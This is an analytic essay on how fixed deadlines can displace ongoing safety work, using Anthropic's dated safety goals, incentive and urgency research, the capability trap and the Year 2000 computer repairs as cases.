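# How Dated Deadlines Distort Where Organisations Spend Safety Effort

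## Deadlines, standing duties and what counts as distortion

Organisations that manage a serious hazard usually have to complete some safety work by a fixed date and carry out other safety work continuously. The same specialists and managers often do both, so a deadline for one task can change how much attention they give the others. Whether this reduces safety depends on how much the other work contributed to safety and what would have happened to the dated task without a deadline.

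Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, had both deadline-driven and open-ended safety work in early 2026. *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of the company's safety targets, includes a goal from 19 February to write an internal report by 1 April on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. Anthropic offers many customers "zero data retention", which protects sensitive information but makes misuse harder to detect if everyone has it. Staff finished the report on 29 March. Over the same weeks, the company was testing its safeguards against misuse, with no finishing date, partly by attacking them on purpose ("red-teaming") and partly by paying outsiders who found a way round them. Anthropic's account of the report doesn't include staff hours, so the case shows the two kinds of work running side by side but is not evidence that the deadline harmed the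 testing.

"Frontier AI" means general-purpose AI that matches or exceeds the most advanced models of its day. This is roughly the definition in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the voluntary promises 16 companies made in May 2024. California's law SB 53 instead uses a measurable threshold of more than 10^26 computing operations in training, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

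A safety framework is a document an AI company publishes to explain how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine companies whose frameworks include capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model requires stronger protection.

### How an obligation can be timed

In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, the political scientists Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) define a deadline as a target time for a decision or task, with a penalty for the responsible party if it misses that time. A dated deadline is one whose target time is a calendar date, such as Anthropic's 1 April.

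A deadline may not change behaviour. Carpenter and colleagues describe a dean who allows professors at most 30 minutes to grade a term paper. Professors who already take 15 minutes will change nothing, while those who take an hour will have to work differently. A deadline can also fail because there is no penalty for missing it. The US Congress passed the REAL ID Act, which sets standards for identity cards, in 2005. In *Compelling Compliance*, Sylvester (2024) notes that enforcement was then set for 7 May 2025, 17 years after the original date. Sylvester also reports that between 1995 and 2014 federal agencies missed more than 1,400 deadlines set by Congress, over half of the total.

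The penalty for missing a deadline can also be reputational. Anthropic's safety framework, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), describes the company's dated goals as "not hard commitments" and promises to grade progress on them in public. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research group GovAI, highlights the company's remark that falling short would "reflect poorly" on it. Such a goal still counts as a deadline because Carpenter and colleagues allow for implicit penalties, but it is a weak one because the company can move the date to avoid embarrassment. Legislators can impose stronger penalties. SB 53 requires the largest developers to comply with the frameworks they publish and provides for civil penalties. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European requirements.

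A standing duty is an obligation with no end date. The companies at Seoul accepted one when they promised to "continually invest" in their ability to assess and limit risk, and to assign sufficient resources to that work. In the same text, each company also promised to publish a safety framework by a deadline, the next AI summit, which France held in February 2025. The UK government's page for the promises, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), shows that more organisations had signed up by 7 February 2025, so some had far less time than the original group to meet the same deadline.

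A recurring date is a deadline that returns on a known schedule. Under SB 53, for example, a large developer must review its framework at least once a year. Recurring dates can leave too little time for the work. Anthropic (2026) admits in its framework's update log that in 2024 it finished a round of model evaluations three days after its three-month interval had ended. The company said the delay had let its teams draw out the model's abilities more thoroughly, and it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality evaluations.

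An as-of date is the single day whose conditions determine compliance, whatever held before or after it. Anthropic's framework has something close to this. The company promises a Risk Report every three to six months, and each report describes the publicly deployed models and their protections as they stood on a "coverage date" no more than 30 days before publication. With a pure as-of date, protections could lapse between reports without anyone having to mention it. Anthropic has partly closed that gap by promising that each report will also cover noteworthy departures, including temporary ones, from the practices in the previous report.

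A trigger is an event or measured threshold, not a calendar date, that brings an obligation into force. A Californian developer that discovers a critical safety incident has 15 days to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to tell a suitable authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A trigger often starts a short deadline like these, but nobody can know the date in advance. Anthropic also had six weeks from the completion of its data retention report to announce either a new goal or a decision not to set one. On 5 May the company chose not to set one, saying that it had begun a major project on the subject and that other internal processes would move the work forward without a public date.

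One rule can mix several of these. The European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in April 2016 as *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). Article 99 put the regulation into force twenty days after publication but delayed its application until 25 May 2018. From that date, regulators could enforce ongoing duties over personal data. Elizabeth Denham, then the UK's Information Commissioner, saw that organisations might easily treat the date as the end of their work. Think Digital Partners (2018) reported her warning that preparation for the GDPR would have to continue after the date, unlike the Year 2000 computer repairs, which had a natural end.

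### Concentration and distortion

Managers and legislators set deadlines to concentrate effort. A team that drops other work in March to finish a report by 1 April is responding as intended, and anyone who objects should be able to name a better use of those hours. Gersen and O'Connell (2008), in *Deadlines in Administrative Law*, a legal and statistical study of US agencies, accept that deadlines shift resources away from work without deadlines, and add that this is desirable in some contexts. A deadline can make an agency take useful action when it would otherwise stall.

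Anthropic (2026) gives a similar reason for publishing its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists its current dated goals. Many of these goals need different departments to work together, and the company hopes that a public goal will act as a "forcing function" for that cooperation. It concedes in its safety framework that such work can conflict with immediate commercial priorities. Effort for a dated safety task therefore need not come from other safety work. If the hours are taken from a product launch, monitoring does not suffer and total risk may well fall.

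Displacement occurs when effort moves to a dated task and the work it was taken from goes undone. Suppose an engineer who normally reviews misuse alerts spends two weeks on a report. The report has displaced the review if nobody reads the alerts during those weeks, but not if a colleague covers for the engineer.

Bunching is the clustering of work or compliance on or just before a known date. Carpenter and colleagues test for it in a regulator's decisions by checking whether decisions are more likely at the deadline than at each of three other times: shortly before it, shortly after it, and at the same point in a review before the deadline existed. Finishing on the last day is harmless in itself but becomes a safety concern when the work is rushed. The same researchers link drug approvals just before a deadline to more safety problems later.

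Decay is the fall in effort or compliance once the date has passed, although the duty continues. Such a fall is easier to observe than to interpret. One of Anthropic's goals, with a target date of 1 October 2026, included checking samples of the data and rewards it uses to shape Claude's behaviour against the company's published principles for the model. On 19 October the company reported that it no longer ran the check routinely, because the check had found nothing that existing reviews were not already catching, and that a recent re-run had again flagged nothing. On this account the company lost little by stopping, but the evidence comes from the data it sampled, and the check might still find something in a later batch.

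Displacement, bunching or decay counts as distortion only when it leaves total risk higher than it would have been under another plan that the same people could have carried out in the same time. For example, the split of hours between a dated task and standing duties is distorted when one more hour on standing duties would have reduced risk by more than the last hour on the dated task did.

Part of a project can be distortion even when the rest is not. Suppose a team preparing a report spends 100 hours uncovering serious gaps in its defences and another 50 improving the prose. If the team took those 50 hours from reviewing alerts, and the review had been catching real misuse, the time spent on the prose was distortion, even though the other 100 hours were well spent.

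Anthropic made a comparison of this kind in May 2026. It had promised to finish the first phase of a research project on extreme security practices by 15 May. This phase was to produce an inventory of the components needed, with a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines. Ten days before the deadline, Anthropic moved it to 30 September to free people and money for a long list of more ordinary security improvements, which it expected to benefit safety more. If it had kept to 15 May despite expecting this, it would have distorted its effort by its own estimate. The improvements were themselves a roadmap goal, with a target of July 2027 in the October 2026 version, so the choice is weak evidence of how standing duties fare against dated deadlines. It does show an advantage of a soft penalty, since the company could correct its priorities with no more than a public note.

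A deadline may distort effort and still be worth having. The test for distortion compares how an organisation divided its effort with the best division available, but without a deadline the organisation might have produced neither the report nor better monitoring. Carpenter and colleagues likewise allow that the benefits of faster, more predictable decisions in drug reviews could outweigh the harm from hurried ones.

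### The argument in five premises

The argument that dated deadlines distort safety effort runs as follows, with the main objection to each step.

1. Effort is limited in the short run. An organisation can seldom recruit and train specialists in the weeks before a date. Against this, the date may bring new money: when Congress put the US drug regulator under review deadlines in 1992, it also provided for fees from drug companies that would pay for more staff.

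2. A date raises the cost of neglecting one task relative to others. Anyone can see a missed deadline at once, as Carpenter and colleagues observe, while the costs of poorer decisions are uncertain and slow to appear. The objection is that many dates carry no penalty that anyone fears, as the long postponement of REAL ID suggests.

3. Effort therefore moves to the dated task. Gersen and O'Connell treat this as a plain consequence of limited resources, although in their data deadlines speeded up agencies only modestly. But a date may also wake idle capacity, in which case the dated task gains and no other work loses.

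4. The effort moves from work that matters more at the margin, meaning work where one more hour would have prevented more harm. Here the objection is that people tend to put dates on the things that matter most, and Gersen and O'Connell did find that deadlines fall mainly on the more important regulatory actions.

5. The effort does not return afterwards, either to the work that lost it or to the continuing duties that began on the date. In reply, some jobs are really finished when the date arrives, and then effort ought to fall.

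If effort is scarce and moves towards the deadline, that shows only that deadlines concentrate effort. Whether this is distortion depends on the claim about marginal value, which is the hardest to check because incidents that monitoring prevents can't be counted. How long any harm lasts depends on whether the effort returns. If the engineer goes back to the alerts in April, the organisation has been exposed for a few weeks. That could be long enough for an attacker, but it is a smaller problem than a monitoring team losing its people permanently.

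Rushed work needs a separate argument because a hurried decision can raise risk without taking time from any other task. In that case, the better alternative is to spread the same work over more time.

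## Why a fixed date draws effort from other work

A manager who cares about total risk could leave the monitoring team to its usual work when a deadline approaches. Economists, psychologists and management researchers have offered four explanations of why managers so often don't. Managers may be responding to rewards, to failures that are easier to see than others, to the feeling of urgency itself, or to a shortage of capacity caused by earlier neglect. Some of the evidence comes from companies, and some only from individuals choosing between small paid tasks.

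### Rewards for the work that someone can measure

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drop whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity and creative thinking. In the paper's model, the critics can be right even when the measure is perfectly accurate.

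In a simple version, a worker spends d hours on a dated task and s hours on a standing duty. The effort costs the worker C(d + s), which depends only on the total, so an hour of one is as tiring as an hour of the other. People will do some work without a bonus, so this cost is lowest at some positive number of hours, T. The employer's benefit is B(d, s). The standing duty is essential, which means that B(d, 0) = 0 however large d is. The employer can measure only the result of the dated task, x, so pay takes the form

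pay = αx + β

where β is a fixed wage and α is the bonus for each unit of measured result.

With no bonus (α = 0), the worker puts in T hours and doesn't mind how they are split, so the employer can ask for the best division. With any positive bonus, only hours on the dated task earn extra pay, though hours on the standing duty are just as tiring. The worker therefore moves every hour to the dated task. Both s and the employer's benefit then fall to zero, so the employer does best by paying a fixed wage.

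Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to an actual deadline. Home remodelling contracts rarely reward builders for finishing on time, although delays are common and can badly disrupt a household. Commercial building contracts often include such a reward. Their explanation is that commercial buyers can specify and check quality, so a builder can't save time by neglecting it, while a homeowner has no good measure of attention to detail or helpful advice. As a rival explanation, they mention that homeowners often change the design midway, which would nullify a completion clause.

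The worker abandons the standing duty completely only because the two kinds of work compete hour for hour. In a more general version, the best bonus rate is

B_d − B_s × (C_ds / C_ss)

scaled down for the worker's dislike of risk and for noise in the measure. B_d and B_s are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the dated task and the standing duty. C_ds is the amount by which effort on one task raises the cost of further effort on the other, and C_ss is the rate at which the standing duty becomes more tiring as the worker does more of it. If the tasks compete, C_ds is positive and the bonus should be smaller. If they help each other, C_ds is negative and the bonus should be larger. Writing a safety report could have this second effect if the engineers who write it learn things that make misuse alerts quicker to review.

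A penalty for lateness works like the bonus, so α is also positive for a manager whose promotion depends on meeting a date. One remedy in the paper is to give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the hard-to-measure tasks to another. This protects monitoring only if managers can't reassign the monitoring staff when the date gets close.

Studies of how firms pay people offer evidence for this theory. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research by Anderson and Schmittlein on electronic component makers, which used their own sales staff in some districts and independent representatives in others. Difficulty in measuring what each salesperson sold was the best predictor of an in-house sales force. In fast food, franchise holders kept at least 90% of their sales after royalties, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit bonus. The model accounts for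 both patterns, since an employer that also needs unmeasured work done should avoid strong rewards for the work it can measure. But these studies did not test whether people spend less time on a standing duty as a deadline approaches.

### Harm that takes time to appear

Even without a bonus, managers may favour the dated task because people notice a missed date sooner than poor work, as Carpenter and colleagues observed. Neglected work can be similarly hard to see in company accounts. Because equipment is so hard to value, accountants usually start with its original cost and write it down on a fixed schedule, as Holmstrom and Milgrom note. A factory that skips three months of maintenance can therefore report the same asset value as one that did the work.

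Chance also makes the harm harder to see. Suppose that neglecting a safety duty creates a 1% risk each week of an incident costing 1,000. Over five weeks, the expected harm is 50, but about 95% of managers who neglect the duty will meet their date, see no incident, and have some reason to think the duty was unnecessary. If an incident happens six months later, investigators may not connect it with a staffing decision that everyone has forgotten.

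A missed deadline is easier to see than the delayed harm from neglected work. This difference can mislead conscientious managers as well as selfish ones, because both learn from what they see. The effect is also hard to test in organisations, because researchers have to trace the same delayed harm that the managers couldn't.

### A staffing decision in numbers

Suppose that moving one person from monitoring to a dated task for five weeks raises the chance of meeting the date by 0.2. Missing the date would do 100 units of harm, so the move is worth 0.2 × 100 = 20. Neglecting the monitoring causes 10 units of expected harm a week, or 50 in total, so the move leaves the organisation 30 units worse off.

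The manager who decides may weigh the harm differently. If the manager bears the full consequences of a missed date but only one fifth of the harm from neglecting other work, that harm counts as 10. Moving effort to the dated work then looks like a gain of 10, so the manager does it. The table varies one assumption at a time.

| Situation | Gain from moving | Harm from neglect | Net for the organisation | Net as the manager counts it | Does the manager move the person? |
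|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 20 | 50 | −30 | +10 | Yes, wrongly |
| Neglect causes harm of only 2 a week | 20 | 10 | +10 | +18 | Yes, rightly |
| Missing the date costs 400 | 80 | 50 | +30 | +70 | Yes, rightly |
| Manager bears half of the harm | 20 | 50 | −30 | −5 | No, rightly |
| Manager bears one fifth of the harm and one fifth of the cost of missing the date | 20 | 50 | −30 | −6 | No, rightly |

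Moving the person is right whenever the rise in the chance of success, multiplied by the loss from missing the date, exceeds the weekly harm multiplied by the number of weeks. With the other numbers unchanged, this is true if the weekly harm is below 4 or the loss from missing the date is above 250.

The last row shows that a manager can bear a small share of the harm and still decide well. The manager in the original case makes a mistake because they bear all the consequences of lateness but little of the harm from weak monitoring. An entire organisation can be in the same position if it pays the fine for lateness while the public suffers most of the harm.

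The organisation could also lend the person for fewer than five weeks. If the person does the most useful work first, the first week might raise the chance of success by 0.12, the second by 0.04, and the last three by 0.04 between them. The first week is worth 12 and causes harm of 10, so the organisation should lend the person for that week. The second is worth only 4 and causes the same harm, so the person should go back after the first. A manager who counts only 2 of each week's harm will keep the person for the second week too.

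### Urgency that has no bearing on the reward

The manager in that example reasons correctly from distorted incentives. Zhu, Yang and Hsee (2018), in *The Mere Urgency Effect*, looked for a different error, in which people choose the task with the shorter deadline even though they can see that it pays less and that the deadline makes no difference.

The Press Herald, which interviewed Zhu, described a laboratory experiment in which 124 people chose between writing two product reviews, one earning three chocolates and the other five. When only the rewards differed, almost everyone chose the five. Another group were told they had 10 minutes to finish the three-chocolate review and 24 hours to finish the other, and 31% of them chose the three. The time limit was no real constraint, since Government Executive (2018) reported that the task descriptions gave a working time of only three minutes.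 It also reported that in one version participants gave up a $25 gift card for a $20 one.

In other experiments, people typed strings of letters backwards for small cash payments. Williams reports in *Why we prioritise urgency over importance* that when people chose between a 12-cent task and a 16-cent task, 35.3% chose the 12-cent task if it had a five-minute limit and 13.9% if it had a 50-minute limit. In another test, the figures were 48.1% and 7.3%. Nobody needed to worry about the shorter limit, yet it shifted about a fifth of choices in the first test and about two fifths in the second. Even so, most people chose the better-paid task in every test.

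*People tend to choose impractical and ineffective approaches to tasks and deadlines* (Ercolano, 2018), a summary from Johns Hopkins University, reports that sensible reasons for doing an urgent task first, such as getting it out of the way before starting something important, did not account for the choices. The researchers think a short time limit takes attention away from the reward. Consistent with this, the effect was stronger among people who thought of themselves as busy, and weaker when people were reminded of the payments at the moment of choice. A safety team near a deadline is likely to be busy, and may have nobody reminding it what the monitoring is worth.

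But these were individuals making a single choice for a few cents or chocolates. An organisation can plan its work, and a colleague can object to a bad plan. *Navigating the Balance Between Urgency and Importance* (Wu, 2024), a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, also found evidence of the opposite error. Participants ordered many tasks with different deadlines and point values. Those who chose as they went along lost points by giving too much weight to importance and too little to deadlines. Those who planned the order in advance came close to the best possible score. The tendency to favour important tasks grew as urgency and importance conflicted more.

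The two sets of results are compatible, because the deadlines in Wu's game affected how many points a player could earn, while Zhu and colleagues deliberately made theirs irrelevant. Together, they suggest that people without a plan are poor at weighing deadlines and can give them too much or too little weight. Neither set of results shows how often a department neglects monitoring because a report feels urgent.

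A distant deadline can also attract too much effort. Ercolano describes a second set of experiments, by Zhu and different colleagues, in which people took a distant deadline as a sign that a task was difficult and committed more time and money to it, even though the date had nothing to do with the difficulty. The effect was weaker when people had experience of the work or the task had clear procedures, so it may matter least for routine compliance work and most for a company's first attempt at a new kind of report.

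### Neglect that reduces later capacity

In the staffing example, the harm stops when the person returns to monitoring, but *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) explains why it may continue. A team's output depends on the hours it works and on its capability, meaning how much it gets done in an hour. Capability declines unless people spend time on maintenance, training and better methods. A team that falls short of a target can spend more hours on output or on capability, but only the first brings a quick result.

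A hypothetical monitoring team with 40 hours a week spends 8 hours keeping its detection tools up to date and 32 hours reviewing alerts. At 5 alerts an hour, it reviews 160 a week. Management then asks for 180 a week by the end of the month. The team cuts maintenance to 4 hours and reviews alerts for 36 hours at the same rate, so it meets the target and appears to have become more productive.

As the tools go out of date, the rate falls to 4.5 alerts an hour, and the team reviews only 162 in 36 hours. To get back to 180, it has to give up maintenance and review for all 40 hours. When the rate then falls to 4 an hour, the team reviews 160 alerts in 40 hours, the number it started with, but it has no maintenance time left to cut and its tools are still deteriorating.

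Repenning and Sterman call this the capability trap. Organisations fall into it easily because the early results are good. Getting out is hard because restoring the 8 hours of maintenance reduces output before it recovers, and a manager with a date to meet next month has little reason to accept that fall. A team that prevents a breakdown also has nothing to point to afterwards, which is the problem described in the title of their paper.

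Any demanding target can start the trap, even without a calendar date. A single deadline may do no lasting damage if the team catches up on maintenance straight afterwards, but the harm grows if it doesn't. Suppose that in the staffing example the returning person needs ten weeks to clear the backlog, and the organisation suffers harm of 5 a week during that time. This adds 50 to the original harm of 50. In the table, when missing the date meant a loss of 400, moving the person was right because the gain of 80 exceeded the harm of 50. With the backlog included, moving the person is wrong because the total harm of 100 exceeds the gain.

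Repenning and Sterman's evidence for the trap comes from case studies of companies trying to improve their processes. They also used simulations to show how the decline could arise. Case studies can show that the trap exists and how managers fall into it, but not how common it is or how much of it is due to deadlines.

### What deadlines achieve

People also neglect important work when it has no deadline. Zhu told the Press Herald that she kept putting off an annual medical check-up because she always had a presentation or paper due the next day. Setting a date for the check-up might have been the best remedy.

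Economists explain this kind of delay by assuming that people give extra weight to the present. Suppose a task takes 10 units of effort today and would take 12 tomorrow. Someone who counts tomorrow's effort at 80% of its true size judges it to be 9.6 units and puts the task off. A deadline tonight would save them 2 units. But a deadline also prevents people from waiting for better conditions. If help arriving tomorrow would cut the task to 5 units, the same deadline would waste 5 units.

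*Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance* (2002), by Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch, provides the best-known evidence in favour of deadlines. Participants had three weeks to proofread three texts. They earned 10 cents for each error they found and lost $1 for each day they were late. Some had evenly spaced deadlines, some set their own, and some had only a final deadline. Those with evenly spaced deadlines found the most errors, were late by the fewest days and earned the most.

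The result did not replicate when Hyndman and Bisin (2025) repeated the proofreading study with 124 participants. Their paper, *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance"*, found no significant difference between the three groups on any of these measures. They used a statistic called F, which compares the differences between groups with the variation inside them. F had to reach at least 3.07 to count as significant, but it was 0.181 for errors found, 0.353 for days late and 0.215 for payment. An earlier run with 120 people gave almost identical results. *Psychological Science*, which had published the original study, published the replication in July 2026.

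Hyndman and Bisin did not copy the experiment exactly. They wrote their own instructions because the originals were no longer available, moved the work online, and doubled the payments and penalties. Many of their participants never submitted a text, while the original paper implies that everyone finished. But two other experiments they describe also provide evidence against deadlines. Burger, Charness and Lynham (2011) offered people $95 for studying 75 hours over five weeks. More than 60% of those with only a final deadline succeeded, compared with about 40% of those who also had weekly deadlines. In an experiment by Bisin and Hyndman (2020), people with strict deadlines waited until the date was close, found the work harder than they had expected, and completed less of it.

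In Hyndman and Bisin's study, participants with intermediate deadlines finished tasks earlier but did no better overall. About nine in ten of those who could set their own binding deadlines did so, which suggests that people overestimate how much deadlines help them. Finishing a safety task earlier may still be worthwhile, since the protection starts preventing harm sooner.

These experiments all tested individuals, and individual procrastination is only one reason for delay in an organisation. Gersen and O'Connell examine another, using evidence from US agencies. Congress gives an agency more work than its staff can do at once, so the agency has to postpone something. Legislators can't easily tell from outside whether a rule is late because of careful work, a lack of staff or reluctance to carry out the law. A deadline lets them put one task ahead of others without supervising the agency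 day by day, and it gives people waiting for the rule a basis for going to court.

The staffing example shows what such a deadline can correct. Suppose that delay does 500 of harm to the public but the agency's managers feel only one fifth of that, while they feel all of the harm from disrupting their existing work. Moving the person is worth 0.2 × 500 = 100 to the public and causes harm of 50, so it ought to happen. The managers count the gain as only 20, which is less than 50, so they leave the person where they are. A penalty that made them feel the full harm of delay would correct this. But to set it well, Congress would need to know which undated work the agency will drop, and the agency is much better placed to know that.

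## Work put off during the Year 2000 computer repairs

In 1998, the head of the US Internal Revenue Service told Congress that the start dates of 28 provisions in a tax reform bill threatened the agency's plan to repair its computers before the year 2000. Congress postponed 13 of the provisions. Unusually, legislators knew what a deadline would displace. GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (1999) describes this and other postponements. It is testimony to the Senate by the head of the General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress. The Year 2000 repairs, or Y2K, also provoked a long argument about whether they were worth doing.

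### The fault and its deadline

Computer memory cost about $1 a byte in the early 1960s, according to *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. To save space, programmers stored only the last two digits of each year. This worked until a calculation crossed the end of the century. A four-year insurance policy that starts in 1996 ends in year 00, and 00 − 96 gives a length of −96 years. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) describes an insurer that sent renewals for cover from 1996 to 1900. Martyn Thomas led international Y2K services at the consultancy Deloitte, so he has first-hand knowledge of the repairs but also a stake in how people judge them.

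Nobody could postpone the 1 January 2000 deadline, unlike the REAL ID rules, which officials could put off for 17 years. Many systems had to be ready even earlier because they handled future dates. Visa asked banks to stop issuing cards with the expiry year 00 because a tenth of the machines in shops couldn't read them. Thomas says most companies aimed to finish by December 1998, a year early. The fixed date also made planning easier. The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour* quotes the Australian Treasury as saying the timing was "known precisely", unlike that of most economic disturbances.

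A repair project began with an inventory of everything that might contain the fault. One oil company had more than 40,000 microprocessors on its offshore platforms. Staff then assessed which systems used dates and how important each one was. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers. About 83 of them used dates, and only about three of those had a fault.

Programmers then repaired or replaced the faulty systems and tested the results. They could test for the fault before 2000 by setting a system's clock forward. When Chrysler did this at a car plant in 1997, the security system wouldn't let anyone in or out. A Swedish nuclear plant tried it in 1998, and the computers shut down the reactor.

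Contingency planning came late. According to a National Academies study of the US Air Force's repairs, the government's guide of early 1997 listed 52 key processes, and only two concerned contingency plans. A year later, GAO issued a separate guide to contingency planning. By then, organisations had realised that they couldn't test every system for every fault, so they needed ways to keep working if a system failed.

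### What agencies and companies postponed

The estimated cost of the repairs at the 24 main federal agencies rose from $2.3 billion in February 1997 to $8.7 billion in May 1999. Congress provided $3.35 billion in emergency money. GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), a report on the lessons of the repairs, says agencies could rehire retired staff without the usual cut in their pay or military pension.

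Agencies postponed other work despite the extra money and staff. In September 1998, the State Department stopped all system development unrelated to Y2K. The housing department suspended work on integrating three of its most important systems. The agency that ran Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, delayed all or part of seven provisions of a 1997 law. But GAO reports that several agencies used Y2K emergency funds to make up for receiving less than they requested in their ordinary budgets, even though some of the work had nothing to do with Y2K.

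The demand for computer security work also grew during the repairs. GAO reported serious weaknesses in agencies' computer security in 1998 and expected security to need more resources once the repairs were over. But GAO did not measure how much time agencies took from security work, and nobody knew how much work agencies had postponed in total. There is therefore good evidence that Y2K repairs displaced new projects, but much weaker evidence that they displaced security work.

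Large companies also postponed projects. ESJ's *The Final Stretch* reports a survey of 156 of them from the last months of 1999. The survey found that 82% had deferred installing enterprise resource planning software, which runs functions such as accounts, stock and orders from one system. It also found that 25% had deferred customer relations systems and 15% had deferred selling to consumers online. Most (78%) reported disruption to applications management, which covers the upkeep of existing software.

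Cap Gemini, the consultancy that sponsored the survey, sold Y2K repair services and could hope to sell the postponed projects later, so it had a reason to draw attention to the backlog. The percentages count companies, so a firm that delayed one project by a month counts as much as one that stopped everything. The disruption to upkeep matters most for safety because upkeep is an ongoing duty, whereas a late accounting system costs money but seldom endangers anyone.

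As 2000 approached, many organisations stopped almost all changes to their systems. Buchner explains in the 1999 trade column *The Root of the Problem* that such a freeze prevented several problems from occurring at once and made the cause of a failure easier to find. In May 1999, the White House budget office told agencies to allow only absolutely necessary changes, because any change could introduce a fault into a system that had already passed its tests. At least six agencies imposed or planned restrictions.

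A freeze is a safety measure, but it also delays useful changes, which may include security improvements. Buchner expected the effect on backlogs to be brief, since companies had always had more software projects than they could finish. If he was right, some of the delays that companies blamed on Y2K would have happened anyway.

### Repairs with an expiry date

The most reliable repair was to expand every year to four digits. This was expensive because programmers had to change the data, the programs and all the connected systems together. Windowing was cheaper. Programmers left the two digits in place and added a rule that assigned them to a century. With a cut-off at 20, for example, the rule would be:

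- 00 to 19 means 2000 to 2019
- 20 to 99 means 1920 to 1999

The insurance policy then has the right length, since 2000 − 1996 = 4. But in 2020 the computer reads the year as 1920, and the fault returns. Thomas adds that programmers could easily miss a place that needed the rule, and that companies exchanging data had to agree on the same cut-off.

According to *New Scientist*, as cited in Joho the Blog's *Y2K's 1% solution* (2020), 80% of repairs used windowing. Programmers expected companies to replace the systems before the window closed. If a company didn't, it could move the cut-off. Sophos' *Is the Y2K bug alive after all?* gives the example of a system that stops handling the years 1900 and 1901 so that it can handle 2000 and 2001.

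Some software did fail in 2020. Slashdot's *This Year's Y2K20 Bug Came Directly From 'A Lazy Fix'* (2020) cites a *New Scientist* report that the wrestling game *WWE 2K20* stopped working at midnight on 1 January. Its developer released a fix within 24 hours. Splunk, a program that looks for errors in computer systems, turned out in November 2019 to have a similar fault, and its maker also released a fix. *WWE 2K20* did not exist in 1999, so if windowing was to blame, its developers had reused old code or followed an old habit.

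New York's parking meters also began refusing cards on 1 January 2020, but they are doubtful evidence of windowing. The city's transport department said that the payment software had an end date of that day, which would fit windowing. Tom's Hardware's *Y2K20?*, citing *The New York Times*, says that the company operating the meters had failed to update an anti-fraud setting, which could have expired for other reasons.

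These failures were small, and avoiding them might have cost more than it saved. Suppose windowing a system costs 1 unit and expanding its dates costs 5. If the system is still running in 2020 and everyone has forgotten the window, it fails, which costs 20. Windowing is the better choice if the chance of that failure is below 20%, because the expected loss is then less than the 4 units saved. If the owner keeps a record and spends another 1 unit to move the cut-off in time, windowing costs at most 2 units, which is less than expanding the dates even if the system is still running in 2020.

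People also used similar shortcuts without a deadline. The National Academies describe power engineers in Uruguay in the late 1960s who wanted to use river records going back to 1890, but whose database had room only for two-digit years. They invented a code to separate the nineteenth century from the twentieth. The Y2K deadline probably made windowing more common, since expansion needed more testing and coordination, but cost alone could have justified windowing for many systems.

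The deadline did more harm to companies that chose to replace their systems. Thomas says most couldn't resist adding new features, which made the projects more complicated. Many then ran out of time and cut their testing short, which led to later failures that people rarely connected with Y2K.

Windowing was a poor choice mainly where nobody maintained it. Someone had to keep track of the cut-off after the repair was finished, and Thomas says no one knows how many systems will still fail when they reach theirs. The original programmers had made a similar mistake. Alan Greenspan, who chaired the US central bank, told Congress that he had written such programs in the 1960s and 1970s and had never imagined they would last more than a few years.

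### Whether the repairs were worth the money

Slate's *Was Y2K a waste?* gives estimates of worldwide spending that range from about $300 billion to $500 billion. Soon after the date passed, the research firm IDC estimated that organisations had overspent by $66 billion to $76 billion. Computerworld's *Did IS Spend Too Much on Y2K Bug Fix?* divides that overspend into $40 billion to $50 billion on repairs, about $20 billion on contingency planning, and the rest on extra staff for the New Year. On these figures, the overspend was between 13% and 25% of the total.

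The Australian economist John Quiggin thinks organisations wasted most of their effort on Year 2000 repairs. In *The Y2K scare* (2005), he points to places that did much less. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and Italian organisations repaired only critical systems. Many small businesses and schools elsewhere made no repairs. None of these organisations had serious trouble in January 2000. Quiggin concludes that organisations should have repaired their critical systems thoroughly and left the others to "fix on failure", which means repairing them only if they broke.

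He also argues that the evidence for this was available before the date. The consultancy Gartner had predicted that 35% of failures would occur during 1999, implying about twice as many in 2000. No critical system had reportedly failed in 1999, so by that ratio none would fail in 2000. But this calculation assumes that the same kinds of system would fail in both years. Systems that handled future dates failed early, while a faulty clock might give no trouble until midnight on 31 December. The lack of failures in 1999 was therefore more reassuring about payrolls and accounts than about industrial machinery.

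Thomas replies that the countries that started late benefited from the work of those that started early. Suppliers had corrected their products by then, and programmers had much better tools. In 1996, repairs to large business systems cost $1 to $2 per line of code, and people expected the price to pass $4 by 1998, but it fell to a few cents. Italy also did more than Quiggin's account suggests. Estimates that Thomas quotes put Y2K spending at $34 billion in the United States and $2.5 billion in Italy. Telephone lines are a rough guide to how many digital systems a country had, and by these estimates Italy spent about half as much per line as the United States ($97 against $195).

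Quiggin gives two answers to the argument about late starters. The first is that if safety depended on checking huge numbers of individual devices, as officials had said, Italy could not have relied on checks done elsewhere. The second is that if waiting was cheaper, Australia should have waited too. The first answer is strong against the official account of the danger, though it doesn't apply to software that many organisations bought from the same supplier. The second is good advice for a single country, but not every country could have waited, because someone had to pay for the tools.

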